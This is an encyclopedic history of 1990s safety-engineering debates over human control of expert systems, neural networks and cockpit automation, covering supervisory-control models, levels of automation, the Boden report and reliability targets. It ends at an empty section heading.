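# Human control of complex intelligent systems: the safety-engineering arguments of the 1990s

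## Expert systems, learning machines and safety engineering around 1990

Human control of complex intelligent systems is the problem of deciding which judgements people should keep when computers take over part of the running of a reactor, an aircraft or a hospital ward. Engineers had faced it with ordinary automation for decades, but it took a new form in the 1980s, when programs from artificial intelligence research began to come into practical use. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), a study for NASA, John Rushby defined such software as programs that use search and heuristics (rules of thumb) to perform functions people had thought required human judgement, knowledge or intelligence. Safety engineers knew roughly how to argue that a pump controller was fit for use, but there was no agreed way to argue this for a program that did a specialist's job.

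Much of the demand for expert systems came from control rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), which records a meeting held in Vienna in October 1988, traces the interest to the spread of displays and alarm panels, which had come to overburden operators with detail. Accidents make this worse. Peter Tye and Jean-Claude Amrouni's *EXPRIME An Expert System to Analyse Primary Heat Transport System Accidents* cites observations from 1951 of people in a crisis, in which about 15 per cent stayed organised and efficient, some 70 per cent carried on but were disoriented to varying degrees, and 15 per cent panicked or froze. A program that could sort the alarms and identify the fault would therefore help most in an accident, when a wrong diagnosis would also do the most harm.

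### From readings to advice

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, has three main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules, usually drawn from interviews with specialists. The working memory holds the readings, alarms and conclusions so far in the current case. The inference engine matches the rules against the working memory. EXPRIME, an experimental program for diagnosing loss of coolant in a reactor, had this structure. Three invented rules about the same kind of accident can show how it works.

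1. IF coolant pressure is low AND the amount of coolant is falling, THEN the primary circuit is leaking.
2. IF the primary circuit is leaking AND radiation in the containment building is high, THEN the leak is inside the containment.
3. IF the leak is inside the containment AND emergency injection is off, THEN advise the operator to start emergency injection.

If the instruments show low pressure, falling coolant, high radiation and no injection, the engine finds that both conditions of rule 1 hold and adds "the primary circuit is leaking" to the working memory. That entry and the radiation reading satisfy rule 2, whose conclusion satisfies rule 3, and the advice appears on the screen. This method of working from readings to conclusions is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as a leak inside the containment, and looks for rules and readings that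 would establish it. Tye and Amrouni chose forward chaining because reactor data keep changing and the answer has to come fast. Their personal computer could not run inference and take in data at the same time, so the program froze its working memory during inference and updated it in bursts.

If the coolant escapes through a broken steam-generator tube, it leaves the containment and enters the steam circuit. Radiation in the containment stays normal, so rule 2 never applies and no advice appears, even though none of the three rules is false. Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, called this the problem of consequential safety. Even if a knowledge base contains no demonstrable error and the programs run exactly as intended, the advice may be unsafe because knowledge of the field is incomplete.

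Specialists are seldom certain of their rules, so EXPRIME gives each conclusion a confidence factor C between 0 and 1. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program turns each factor into odds, R = C/(1 − C), multiplies the odds and converts the product back to a confidence factor. Factors of 0.8 and 0.75 become odds of 4 and 3, and the product, 12, gives a combined confidence of 12/13, or about 0.92. This calculation assumes that the two rules rest on independent evidence, and it would raise the confidence just as much if both depended on the same faulty pressure gauge.

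### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A neural network can do the same diagnostic job without rules. It takes the readings as numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sends on a value that depends on that sum. Each output unit stands for one fault. The weights start out arbitrary. During training, the developer feeds in examples with known faults, and a learning algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The result is a table of weights, none of which corresponds to rule 2.

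In two reports from the University of Sheffield, Jalel and Nicholson tried both approaches to diagnosing faults in nuclear reactors. *Expert Systems for Fault Diagnosis in Nuclear Reactor Control* (1990) describes a backward-chaining rule system for a small test reactor, which they ran on a personal computer with simulated plant data. The companion report, *The Application of Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis in Nuclear Reactors* (1990), uses a neural network for the same task. An inspector could read the expert system's program and dispute a particular rule, but could check the network only by trying inputs and looking at the outputs.

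A self-tuning controller is like the network in this respect, although it comes from control engineering. An ordinary industrial controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, and an engineer fixes the weight, or gain, of each. Linkens (1990), in *AI in control systems engineering*, explains that process plants had hardly moved beyond this kind of controller because more advanced design methods need a detailed mathematical model, which aerospace engineers commonly have and process engineers often lack. A self-tuning controller estimates from recent measurements how the plant responds and recalculates its own gains, so the engineer who wrote the procedure does not know in advance which gains it will choose.

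Rule-based systems, like learning systems, can be unpredictable. Rushby points out that when several rules match at once, the inference engine must choose which to pursue, and that a trivial difference in the input can change that choice and produce a very different answer. An engineer can read every rule and still not know how a few thousand of them will behave together. The two kinds of system still need different evidence, however. Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, observed that neural networks need statistical safety arguments, which estimate how well the system handles inputs absent from its training.

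### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings, such as coolant below the top of a reactor core or two aircraft on converging paths. (In reliability mathematics, "hazard rate" instead means the rate of failure at a given moment among items that have survived until then.) Reliability is the probability that a system will run without failure for a stated time in stated circumstances. Rushby shows why the circumstances matter with a made-up text editor whose reliability over eight hours is 0.97 for a secretary and 0.83 for a hacker.

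Safety differs from reliability. A protection system that shuts a reactor down every week for no reason is unreliable, but it doesn't endanger the core. A program can also be reliable, meeting its specification every time, and still be dangerous because the specification left out a hazard. In opening the conference recorded in Górski's *SAFECOMP '93* (1993), Tom Anderson of the University of Newcastle upon Tyne proposed calling a system safe if it will not cause an accident, and measuring departures from that ideal as risk, which combines the likelihood of a loss with its size. He rejected the slogan that safety is paramount, because if it were, the proper course would nearly always be to leave the system unbuilt or switched off.

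Verification checks whether each stage of a design, down to the code, carries out what the stage above it required. Validation checks whether the delivered system meets its users' needs. Both are difficult for expert systems, whose developers often worked by trial and error and wrote no precise specification. To get round this, Rushby separated how well a system ought to perform, which may be hard to state exactly, from how badly it may be allowed to perform. His example is a program that plans how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best plan is hard to define, but it is easy to require that the aircraft stay stable while a tank slides to the back and drops out by parachute. In a second paper, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby (1988) made "how badly can it fail?" the central question about putting many such systems into service.

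Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a system before anyone uses it. A safety case documents this evidence and reasoning as an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. A safety integrity level grades how dependably a safety function must work. The international standard IEC 61508 later set four levels, with 4 the most demanding. The level applies to the function and depends on the risk, so a complex diagnostic program and a simple relay would have to meet the same target if they did the same protective job.

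### Sheridan's model of supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided the standard description of the human role in controlling automated systems. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) used "supervisory control" for the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

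Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes the model as having four units. The human supervisor decides what to do. A human-interactive computer accepts the supervisor's instructions in a convenient language, displays the state of the system, and issues warnings and advice. One or more task-interactive computers carry out the instructions by feedback control, using their own sensors and actuators. The fourth unit is the controlled process. In an airliner, these are roughly the crew, the flight management computer with its keypad and screens, the computers that drive the control surfaces and engines, and the aircraft in the air.

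A descent towards an airport illustrates the supervisor's five tasks. The crew plan the descent, then "teach" the computer by entering altitudes, speeds and a path. They monitor what the aircraft does. They intervene if something goes wrong or the plan changes, by entering a new instruction or taking the controls. Afterwards they learn from the flight and plan the next one better. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, had listed six tasks, with a separate entry for discovering that the automation has failed or finished. The separate entry has some merit, since a crew can watch a display attentively and still miss a failure.

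This arrangement has two feedback loops. The task-interactive computers close the inner loop many times a second, while the human supervisor closes the outer loop slowly, relying mostly on what the human-interactive computer displays. The designer of that computer therefore determines much of what the supervisor can know and do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already objected in 1983 that the arrangement weakens the skills it depends on.

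Sheridan also included expert systems in the model, placing them inside the human-interactive computer, next to the part that passes on commands. He compared them to an organisation's research staff, as against its command staff. The program answers questions and the person gives the orders. Rushby called a program that advises an operator a "decision aid" and one that directly controls another system "autonomous". He doubted that this distinction would hold in practice, and reported a piece of folklore that users either ignore a decision aid or follow it completely, in which case it is an autonomous system "with a human actuator". If the folklore is right, leaving the last step to a person does very little to guarantee human control.

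### Three communities and their meeting places

Dependability researchers came to the subject from work on computers in railways, power stations and aircraft. Their European forum was SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety that began in 1979 under a committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems. SRI International in California, where Rushby worked, and City University in London were important centres. City's Centre for Software Reliability studied how much confidence a given amount of testing can support. Expert systems were marginal to these researchers' work. Only one contributed paper at SAFECOMP '93 has a title that mentions a knowledge-based approach, and that paper is about testing programs.

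The knowledge engineers who built expert systems raised concerns about them in their own journal, *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, and at meetings. At an early meeting in Copenhagen in May 1988, researchers and software builders spent a day discussing how safe such programs were to use. Erik Hollnagel edited the resulting volume, *The Reliability of Expert Systems* (1989). The difficulty, according to the book, was that "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand". Hollnagel listed ways in which expert systems can increase the risks they are meant to reduce, and placed the systems in both the "problem set" and the "solution set". He thought they were best suited to undramatic, routine work that needs a lot of knowledge. Another contributor, J. Robert Taylor, warned that a few hundred rules was the most anyone could manage, and that so many rules might cover only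 one or a few components of a large plant.

J. R. Ravetz, who reviewed the volume for *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, was an outsider to the field who had spent years on the management of uncertainty. He read the book as evidence that formal methods have limits. D. Dubois, whom he called a master of the mathematics of uncertainty, had taken those tools as far as they go and conceded that they do not handle cases such as the fusing of conflicting inferred facts. Such cases arise all the time in systems that work on real data. In Ravetz's reading, handling them takes craft, the "knowing-how" that people build up through long experience and can only partly pass on. This counts against trusting the program alone, and it also means that the builders' confidence in their program rests on a skill that no outside assessor can fully inspect. Ravetz found the book illuminating and not at all surprising,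 and wondered whether a field that had managed so long without such paradoxes needed them now.

By then the worry had reached the public, partly through the Boden report of 1989. J. E. Nicholls, reviewing that report in the same journal, added that an expert system can contain the expert's errors of judgement as well as the programmer's mistakes. Nicholls also noted that few users can evaluate the chain of reasoning a system displays, so the display may only make a wrong answer look right. In 1994 the Institution of Electrical Engineers held a London colloquium on knowledge-based systems for safety-critical applications (IEE, 1994), where Fox and colleagues presented their work on consequential safety.

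The most practical attempt to combine knowledge engineering with safety certification was Safe-KBS, a project within the European Union's research programme for 1994 to 1998. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the French avionics firm Sextant Avionique led the project, and the partners included the Norwegian classification society Det Norske Veritas. They chose three applications: a decision aid for air crews, nuclear energy production and sea transport. For the first two, they planned to re-engineer part of the system and only simulate part of the certification process. Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues (2000) report in *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* that the project produced a development lifecycle and a catalogue of design patterns for safety-critical systems, and found that no single formal method suits everything such a system requires. Robertson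 noted in a talk, *The Use of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Related Domains*, that knowledge-based systems had no safety standard comparable to those for other software, and that software standards often excluded AI.

Human-factors researchers, the third community, studied pilots and plant operators. Most of their evidence came from automation that was already in use and contained no AI. When they did study AI, they tended to ask how it would help the operator. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control*, a set of research slides held by NASA, presents a choice between replacing the operator and amplifying the operator's abilities, and favors a design "to augment, not replace".

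### What was in use and what was planned

Work on expert systems for reactors had begun by the early 1980s. *REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) described one for diagnosing and treating accidents that was still under development in Idaho. Two years later, Sheridan wrote that early decision aids had been used for tasks without time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, and that their use in nuclear plants was planned.

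The working group at the 1988 Vienna meeting knew of about 40 applications in nuclear power and assumed that it had missed others, particularly in the United States and Japan. Most of the countries involved were still building prototypes, and the systems they had put into service were mainly small rule-based programs on personal computers. Électricité de France had a 5,000-rule supervisor for a plant's electric power supply, due to be installed early in 1989. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board had finished a demonstrator for processing alarms and had also studied an on-line plant monitor, but found that conventional software suited the data better. A Canadian project on faults in instrument air systems was listed with a note that it might not go ahead. The Paks power station in Hungary was listed with an operator adviser of 10,000 rules, expected to take 24 person-years of work.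 This was far above Taylor's ceiling of a few hundred rules, so either he was too cautious or the larger projects were going beyond what their builders could check. The meeting's complaint about an "often observed casual approach" to development lends some support to the second explanation.

Nearly all these programs advised a person. The exceptions were a small group of rule-based controllers that acted directly on process plant. The report ruled out expert systems fully replacing the human contribution or "being used in a superior role to a human". It took this as a starting point and offered no argument for it. Ten years later, the IAEA's *Use of Computers to Enhance Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis and Operator Response* (1998) described numerous applications in the industry, but still presented the systems as tools for giving operators timely advice.

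Other fields were no further along. In medicine, the best-known program was Mycin, built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose and treat blood infections. Tye and Amrouni record that it matched or outperformed human experts in tests, but it never entered routine clinical use. For aviation, Rushby relied on a 1980s survey for NASA, which reported that no intelligent cockpit aids existed. Autopilots and flight management computers were common, and the recorded accidents involved these systems. Inagaki illustrates the mismatch between people and "smart machines" with four airliner accidents and incidents between 1985 and 1994. Each involved an autopilot or other conventional flight automation, and none involved an expert system or a neural network.

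## What it means for a person to be in control

Nearly everyone who wrote about these programs wanted people to stay in control of them, but "in control" referred to at least five different arrangements. To illustrate them all, suppose an expert system that diagnoses reactor leaks has concluded that emergency injection should start.

Under *advice*, the program displays its conclusion, and the operator opens the valves or leaves them shut. Under *approval*, the program prepares to open the valves and does so when the operator presses a key. Under *veto*, it announces that it will open them in thirty seconds and does so unless the operator cancels. Under *override*, it opens them at once, and the operator can close them again. Under *control through design*, the program opens the valves and nobody in the control room can close them again. People exercised their control earlier, when they wrote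 the rules, settled the assumptions behind them and decided which plants should have the program.

Approval and veto can look almost identical on a screen, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, the core gets no injection under a right of approval, whereas under a right of veto the injection goes ahead without anyone having considered it.

### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

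The best-known attempt to order such arrangements is a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms for searching the seabed and recovering objects. The scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the condensed version that later authors used. The five arrangements fit onto the scale as follows.

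| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual control |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Recommends one | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Override, if the person has the means |
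| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Override, if the person has the means |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Override, if the person has the means |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Control through design |

The fit is poor from level 7 upwards, where the scale grades how much the person learns about the computer's action but leaves out whether the person can stop it. An operator at level 7 may receive a full account of an action that can't be undone, and one at level 9 may have an off switch but not know that it is needed. The Boeing 737 MAX had a fault of this kind. According to Shneiderman, the designers of its automatic MCAS system were so sure it could not fail that they left it out of the user manual, and pilots had not been trained to switch to manual override, so they had little chance of using it.

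The scale also treats a task as a single decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A control-room program that filtered hundreds of alarms without asking anyone, but only recommended what to do next, would be highly automated in the first two stages and advisory in the third. Its operator would have full control of the action but almost no control over the information about the plant on which the action depends.

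The ten levels also fit poorly when a person and a computer exercise control at the same time, because they suit tasks that one side hands to the other. In the Airbus A320, the pilot moves the stick and the flight computers modify the command before it reaches the control surfaces. Neither has handed the task over, so it is hard to say which level applies.

Shneiderman's more basic objection is that designers who place human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line must trade one for the other, when they need not. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated, and they let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are difficult to reach. He draws human control and automation as two separate axes and recommends aiming high on both. This works well for machines that refine what a person is already doing. It helps less when the person and the machine would decide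 differently, because one of them has to prevail. Shneiderman puts airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons in the corner with high automation and low human control, since nobody has time to intervene. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that he was surprised how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

### The Boden report and its critics

The Boden report, *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1989), was written by a working party that the Council for Science and Society, a British charity, convened under the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Its 76 pages cover finance, law, education, health and military uses. The working party favoured using the programs to give advice, and thought them most effective as knowledgeable assistants to a human expert. Richard Thomas, a Leeds AI researcher who reviewed the report in *Book reviews*, liked the Japanese phrase for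 this, "Job Assistant System".

The group's strongest warnings were about autonomous systems. J. A. G. Hawkins, another of the reviewers in *Book reviews*, described these as systems that directly take actions of some consequence, "without a human authority in the decision loop". Hawkins agreed with the warning, particularly for weapons, where errors do the most damage and secrecy keeps development away from public scrutiny. The working party also reported that it was "pleasantly surprised" to have found few dangerous or undesirable applications. This is compatible with its warning, because almost every expert system then in use gave advice, so a survey of them could show little about the safety of systems that act alone. Thomas accepted the finding given the limited knowledge of the time, but added that dangers might emerge later, as they had with asbestos and high-rise flats.

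Most of the group's proposed remedies were forms of control through design. Its thirteen recommendations included public education, industry standards and codes of practice. The group suggested legislation to prevent people from being misled about the nature of expert systems offered to the public. It also discussed Blay Whitby's Code of Conduct for AI Practitioners, which was aimed at the people who build such systems.

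This kind of control matters even when an operator approves every action. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989), a computer journalist's account of the report, lists five ways in which the programs can fail. The stored information may be wrong, or the rules unreliable. The user may understand a term differently from the people who wrote the program. An unexpected input may disrupt the program. The people whom a conclusion affects may not share the values built into it. An alert operator might catch the first four, but approving each answer does not resolve the fifth. A welfare official who approves every answer about a claimant's entitlements is still applying criteria that somebody else chose, and the claimant has no say in them. Criteria and assumptions also go out of date, so someone has to keep supervising them for as long as the program is in use, not just inspect them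 once before delivery. Users also have to be free to challenge or ignore the program's conclusions.

The reviewers found three different weaknesses. Thomas thought the report would have been much more authoritative if it had been possible to exclude safety-critical applications altogether. Excluding them is the simplest form of control through design, because an inspector can check where a program is installed far more easily than whether its rules are right. But it would also have ruled out the programs for advising reactor operators that nuclear engineers wanted in order to improve safety.

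Hawkins, who worked in industry, complained that the group had counted the risks of using the technology but ignored the risks of not using it while competitors did. He was thinking of unemployment and lost markets, but the point applies to safety too, because an operator without a diagnostic program can also misread an accident. Hawkins also asked which human is in control, a question that the phrase "human control" tends to obscure. A decision aid may let workers settle matters they used to refer to a manager, which shifts control from one person to another rather than to a machine.

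The third reviewer, J. E. Nicholls, wrote in *Book reviews* that many of his fears would be reduced if builders obeyed the sections on regulation and good practice. But he expected people in AI to ignore them, as in the past, "in the rush to get new systems installed", and he found some of the recommendations too vague or impractical to adopt. His doubt about compliance is the most damaging of the three criticisms, because a code of conduct gives people control of a system only if its builders follow it. The nuclear specialists who met in Vienna in 1988 had already complained of casual development practices, even though their industry was supervised far more strictly than most.

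### Rank and feedback loops in the nuclear industry

The Vienna meeting settled the rank of expert systems by denying them a superior role. It also distinguished open-loop systems, which advise a user, from closed-loop systems, which act on the plant themselves. The meeting's conclusions make sense only if one keeps the question of rank separate from this second distinction. For the immediate future, the IAEA report recommends that expert systems drawing on probabilistic safety analysis (calculations of how likely various chains of failures are to damage the core) give operational advice and not control the plant directly. An appendix nevertheless describes closed-loop expert controllers as worthy of further investigation. These prototypes consulted a small set of rules when changing a setting or when starting up or shutting down a process. Placed at the bottom of a hierarchy of controllers,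 they might reduce the load on the supervisory level above.

A controller of this sort acts without prior approval, but it remains subordinate as long as someone above it sets its goals and can overrule it. Conversely, a program that only advises has the superior role in practice if operators always obey it, as in the folklore that Rushby reported, even though it is still formally open-loop. A rule that limits expert systems to advice therefore does not guarantee what the Vienna group wanted.

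### Billings and the pilot's command

The fullest case for human command came from aviation. Charles Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a memorandum for NASA, started from US regulations, which give pilots in command essentially unlimited authority so that they can meet their ultimate responsibility for a safe flight. He treated this as an axiom and derived his other requirements from it. To command effectively, a pilot must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. Because automation can fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it, and monitoring works only if the automation normally behaves predictably. Because pilots can fail too, the automation should also monitor them, and pilot and automation each need to know what the other intends.

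Billings described a range of ways to run an aircraft. At the manual end, the pilot flies directly or shares control with the computers. With more automation, the pilot delegates tasks such as holding a heading or altitude to the autopilot. The last three modes are the most automated. In *management by consent*, the automation pursues goals set by the crew but needs their agreement before each new phase of the flight or certain critical procedures. The A320, the first aircraft Billings knew of that applied this principle, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. In *management by exception*, the automation carries out the whole mission unless the pilot objects, as flight management computers already did. In *autonomous operation*, it follows the designers' instructions and requires no attention from the crew. The McDonnell Douglas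 MD-11 rearranged its own subsystems this way after certain equipment failures, although the crew could go back to manual operation.

Consent corresponds to level 5 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. Exception corresponds to level 6 if the automation announces each step in time for the pilot to stop it, and to level 7 if the pilot finds out afterwards.

Billings was attracted to consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and lets them intervene first. He also saw it as a way to limit the influence of "smart" decision systems, which he expected to enter the cockpit slowly and after long trials elsewhere. He thought these systems should offer options and leave the choice to the crew, and that they should probably not adapt themselves, since adaptation would make them harder to predict. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep pilots from consenting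 out of habit, without considering what they were approving.

It is also unclear how much a single act of consent should cover. Billings observed that the principle, taken to its logical conclusion, would include even the yaw damper, a device that continuously steadies the aircraft's nose, because pilots of older aircraft could switch it off. On that reading, the crew consent to thousands of small corrections by leaving one switch alone, and consent is no longer distinct from exception. The principle is meaningful only if someone specifies which actions need separate consent. Billings proposed requiring consent at each new phase of flight or change in the aircraft's status.

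The memorandum's evidence came from accident investigations, incident reports and field studies, and did not include a trial comparing management by consent with management by exception. Billings acknowledged that accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or declined over ten years of highly automated two-pilot flying, so the overall accident record did not make his case. He was worried about a new class of accidents involving misunderstandings between crew and automation. He described the memorandum as didactic and many of its elements as arguable.

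Five years later, in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) revised the principles, drawing on further experience with such aircraft, and extended them to air traffic management. By then the principles had spread. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* adopts the NASA framework to try to help nuclear power stations avoid the kind of surprises that airlines had met in their cockpits. A chapter on air traffic control from the US National Academies adopts Billings's definition of human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. That definition is easy to accept because it leaves open who prevails when the human and the automation disagree. The controversial part of his doctrine is the separate principle that the human must be in command.

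### Authority, ability and responsibility

Final authority belongs to the person whose decision prevails. The ability to use it depends on having enough time, information and skill, and on controls that work. Courts, employers and accident investigators assign responsibility afterwards. A person may have any one of these without the others.

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it used the controls on the wings to try to hold the aircraft level while the speed fell. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. He regained control only at 9,500 feet, with parts of the tail gone and the wings bent upwards. As Billings recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the autopilot had effectively masked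 the approaching loss of control. The Board nevertheless gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. That finding had some basis, because the instruments did show the problem. But although the captain had final authority throughout, the automation had made it much harder to use in time.

Most of Billings's principles are about this second element. Only the first gives the pilot authority, while the demands for involvement, information and predictability are meant to make that authority usable. A FlightGlobal editorial similarly distinguished the "functional authority" that pilots had learned to delegate to automation from the "executive responsibility" they felt they retained. According to the editorial, the main failure of two decades of cockpit automation came when pilots expected to get that authority back on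 demand.

Plans for a future automated air traffic control system raised the same difficulty on the ground. The engineering firm MITRE stated that pilots would remain responsible for the safe operation of their aircraft and controllers for keeping aircraft apart. Billings agreed but asked whether they would have enough authority to meet those responsibilities. He was particularly uneasy that controllers would have to assume the computer's flight paths were free of conflicts. They would then be responsible for keeping aircraft apart without being able to check that the flight paths did so.

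In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who knew Billings at Ohio State University, recalls him replying to such proposals that the human controller would ultimately be held responsible, and that you cannot hold people responsible for things over which they lack full authority. This argument could support either giving the controller the authority or moving the responsibility to the designers. Billings chose the first because he regarded the operator's legal responsibility as settled.

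The sharpest dispute over final authority concerned limits built into flight controls. A hard limit is one the pilot cannot exceed. The American F-16 fighter and the A320 both had hard limits. A320 pilots could get past certain bank and pitch angles only by switching off parts of the flight control computers or by flying below the values at which the protection cut out. A soft limit resists the pilot but can be overridden. MD-11 pilots could override the aircraft's protection by pulling harder on the controls, and the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 fighters took the same approach.

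Billings preferred soft limits. He argued that hard limits give designers ultimate command while the pilot remains responsible for the flight. He cited a wide-body airliner that needed an abrupt 50-degree bank to avoid a collision, and several crews that exceeded the legal limits on acceleration, nearly all of whom brought their aircraft back, though damaged. These cases show that pilots sometimes need the extra margin, but not how often a hard limit has saved an aircraft from a pilot's mistake, and Billings himself said human error was the dominant cause of accidents. He conceded that such emergencies were too rare to provide much empirical support for either kind of limit. Fox and colleagues, writing about expert systems, also required that an override be possible.

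Pilots can also lose authority through smaller design choices. Some electronic engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle when they detected that it was turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running, and the crew could not disable this feature. Billings called it potentially "insubordinate" automation. The pilot was still legally in command of the aircraft but could not stop a controller from cutting its power.

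### Two hard cases: share trading and missile warning

The Boden report discussed programs that trade shares with one another. Tebbutt (1988), in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, explained that they are attractive because a computer can exploit tiny price movements much faster than a person, so the firm with the best program makes the most money. The working party wrote that the market would "sink like a rock" if every program detected a downturn and sold, with none buying. Thomas thought the finance section already looked dated, probably because the group had written it before the crash of October 1987.

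Requiring a person to approve each trade would protect a firm from its program's mistakes, but the firm would lose the speed it bought the program for. Hawkins's complaint about the cost of not adopting applies fully here, since a cautious firm loses business to a reckless one. A person would have to veto a trade within the same tiny interval. Override is more practical, because a manager can switch the program off, but it would not stop the crash. Each firm would regain control of its own program, and the market would still have no buyers. A program that only gave advice might not prevent the crash either, if many traders followed similar recommendations.

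The Sheridan and Verplank scale cannot represent this problem because it describes one person and one computer, whereas the danger comes from many programs reacting to each other. The working party foresaw computers detecting trends caused by other programs' trading rather than by any real change in the economy. Control over these interactions has to lie with an exchange or a regulator, which can limit what the programs do or suspend all trading. Markets also allow people to undo damage afterwards, a remedy the scale omits. High-frequency trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes in the later "flash crashes", but Shneiderman notes that market managers can often repair the harm if they have adequate logs of the trades.

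Tebbutt imagined computers that report a missile attack on the United States when a satellite has in fact seen a flock of birds. Such a system might only give advice, which would put it near the bottom of the scale of automation, and the commander would have complete authority to disbelieve it. But a war can't be undone, and the commander might have only minutes to decide and little independent evidence to consult. In his later article, Tebbutt wondered whether a person could even take in the necessary information in time. A system low on the scale can therefore leave the person with very little practical control.

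The difference between approval and veto matters a great deal for missile launches. A commander who hesitates over a false alarm prevents a catastrophe by doing nothing if the launch needs approval, but if the system launches unless someone vetoes it, the commander has to prove the alarm false before time runs out. For an emergency reactor shutdown, the safer default is usually to go ahead unless someone vetoes it, because an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. An override is useless once the missiles have been launched, unless they can be stopped in flight.

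Control through design cannot make up the deficit. The working party wrote that because battlefield systems were complex and could not be tested in a realistic setting, nobody could know whether one would work properly "until it is too late". If the builders cannot establish that their assumptions hold, a code of conduct and careful supervision of the rules will not establish it either. That leaves control over the field of use, the kind of exclusion Thomas had wanted for safety-critical systems in general. For example, a government can decide in peacetime, without a deadline, that no warning system may launch anything.

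## The argument that reliability could not be shown

Around 1990, many people doubted that anyone could vouch for an expert system or a neural network. Dependability researchers turned this doubt into a precise, quantitative argument. Its five steps come from different authors, not all of whom would have accepted every step.

1. A function that can kill people must fail very rarely.
2. Before a system goes into service, engineers can establish a very low failure rate only by proving the program correct or by testing it for a very long time.
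3. Knowledge-based systems lack the specification that a proof needs.
4. A learning system changes after the test, so the results no longer apply to it.
5. Engineers therefore cannot establish that either kind of system is reliable enough, and neither should have the last word over a dangerous function.

Because the argument is about evidence, step 5 would exclude even an extraordinarily reliable expert system until somebody could show that it was that reliable.

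### How rare is rare enough

A limit from civil aviation dominated the debate. It allows each kind of catastrophic system failure less than once in a billion flying hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Harper explains the reasoning in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that a new type of aircraft might have a hundred kinds of system failure that could each cause a crash. For the new type to be no more dangerous than existing ones, each kind of failure could occur at a rate of no more than (10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

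Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the figure reasonable. A system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems. Some designers faced stricter targets, such as 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of this order had prompted their 1993 paper.

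Harper, a robotics researcher at the University of the West of England, doubted that the aviation figure suited an intelligent system. The calculation assumed that pilots flew the aircraft and that its systems only carried out their commands. The other nine-tenths of accidents included those caused by human misjudgement and bad weather. A system that makes the judgements itself becomes responsible for some of those accidents, and the old calculation gives no target for them. Harper also suspected that the risk could not be reduced below a certain level, because the surroundings can force a system into danger even when it has decided correctly. His example was an Airbus accident at Warsaw in 1993.

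Many dangerous functions can also tolerate a much higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the danger to patients. A nuclear power station has several layers of protection, so no single layer has to be extremely reliable. At Sizewell B in Suffolk, the computer that shuts the reactor down had a target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, and it was backed up by a separate hard-wired system with a target of one in 10,000. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the failure rate a system is required to meet.

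### What testing can show

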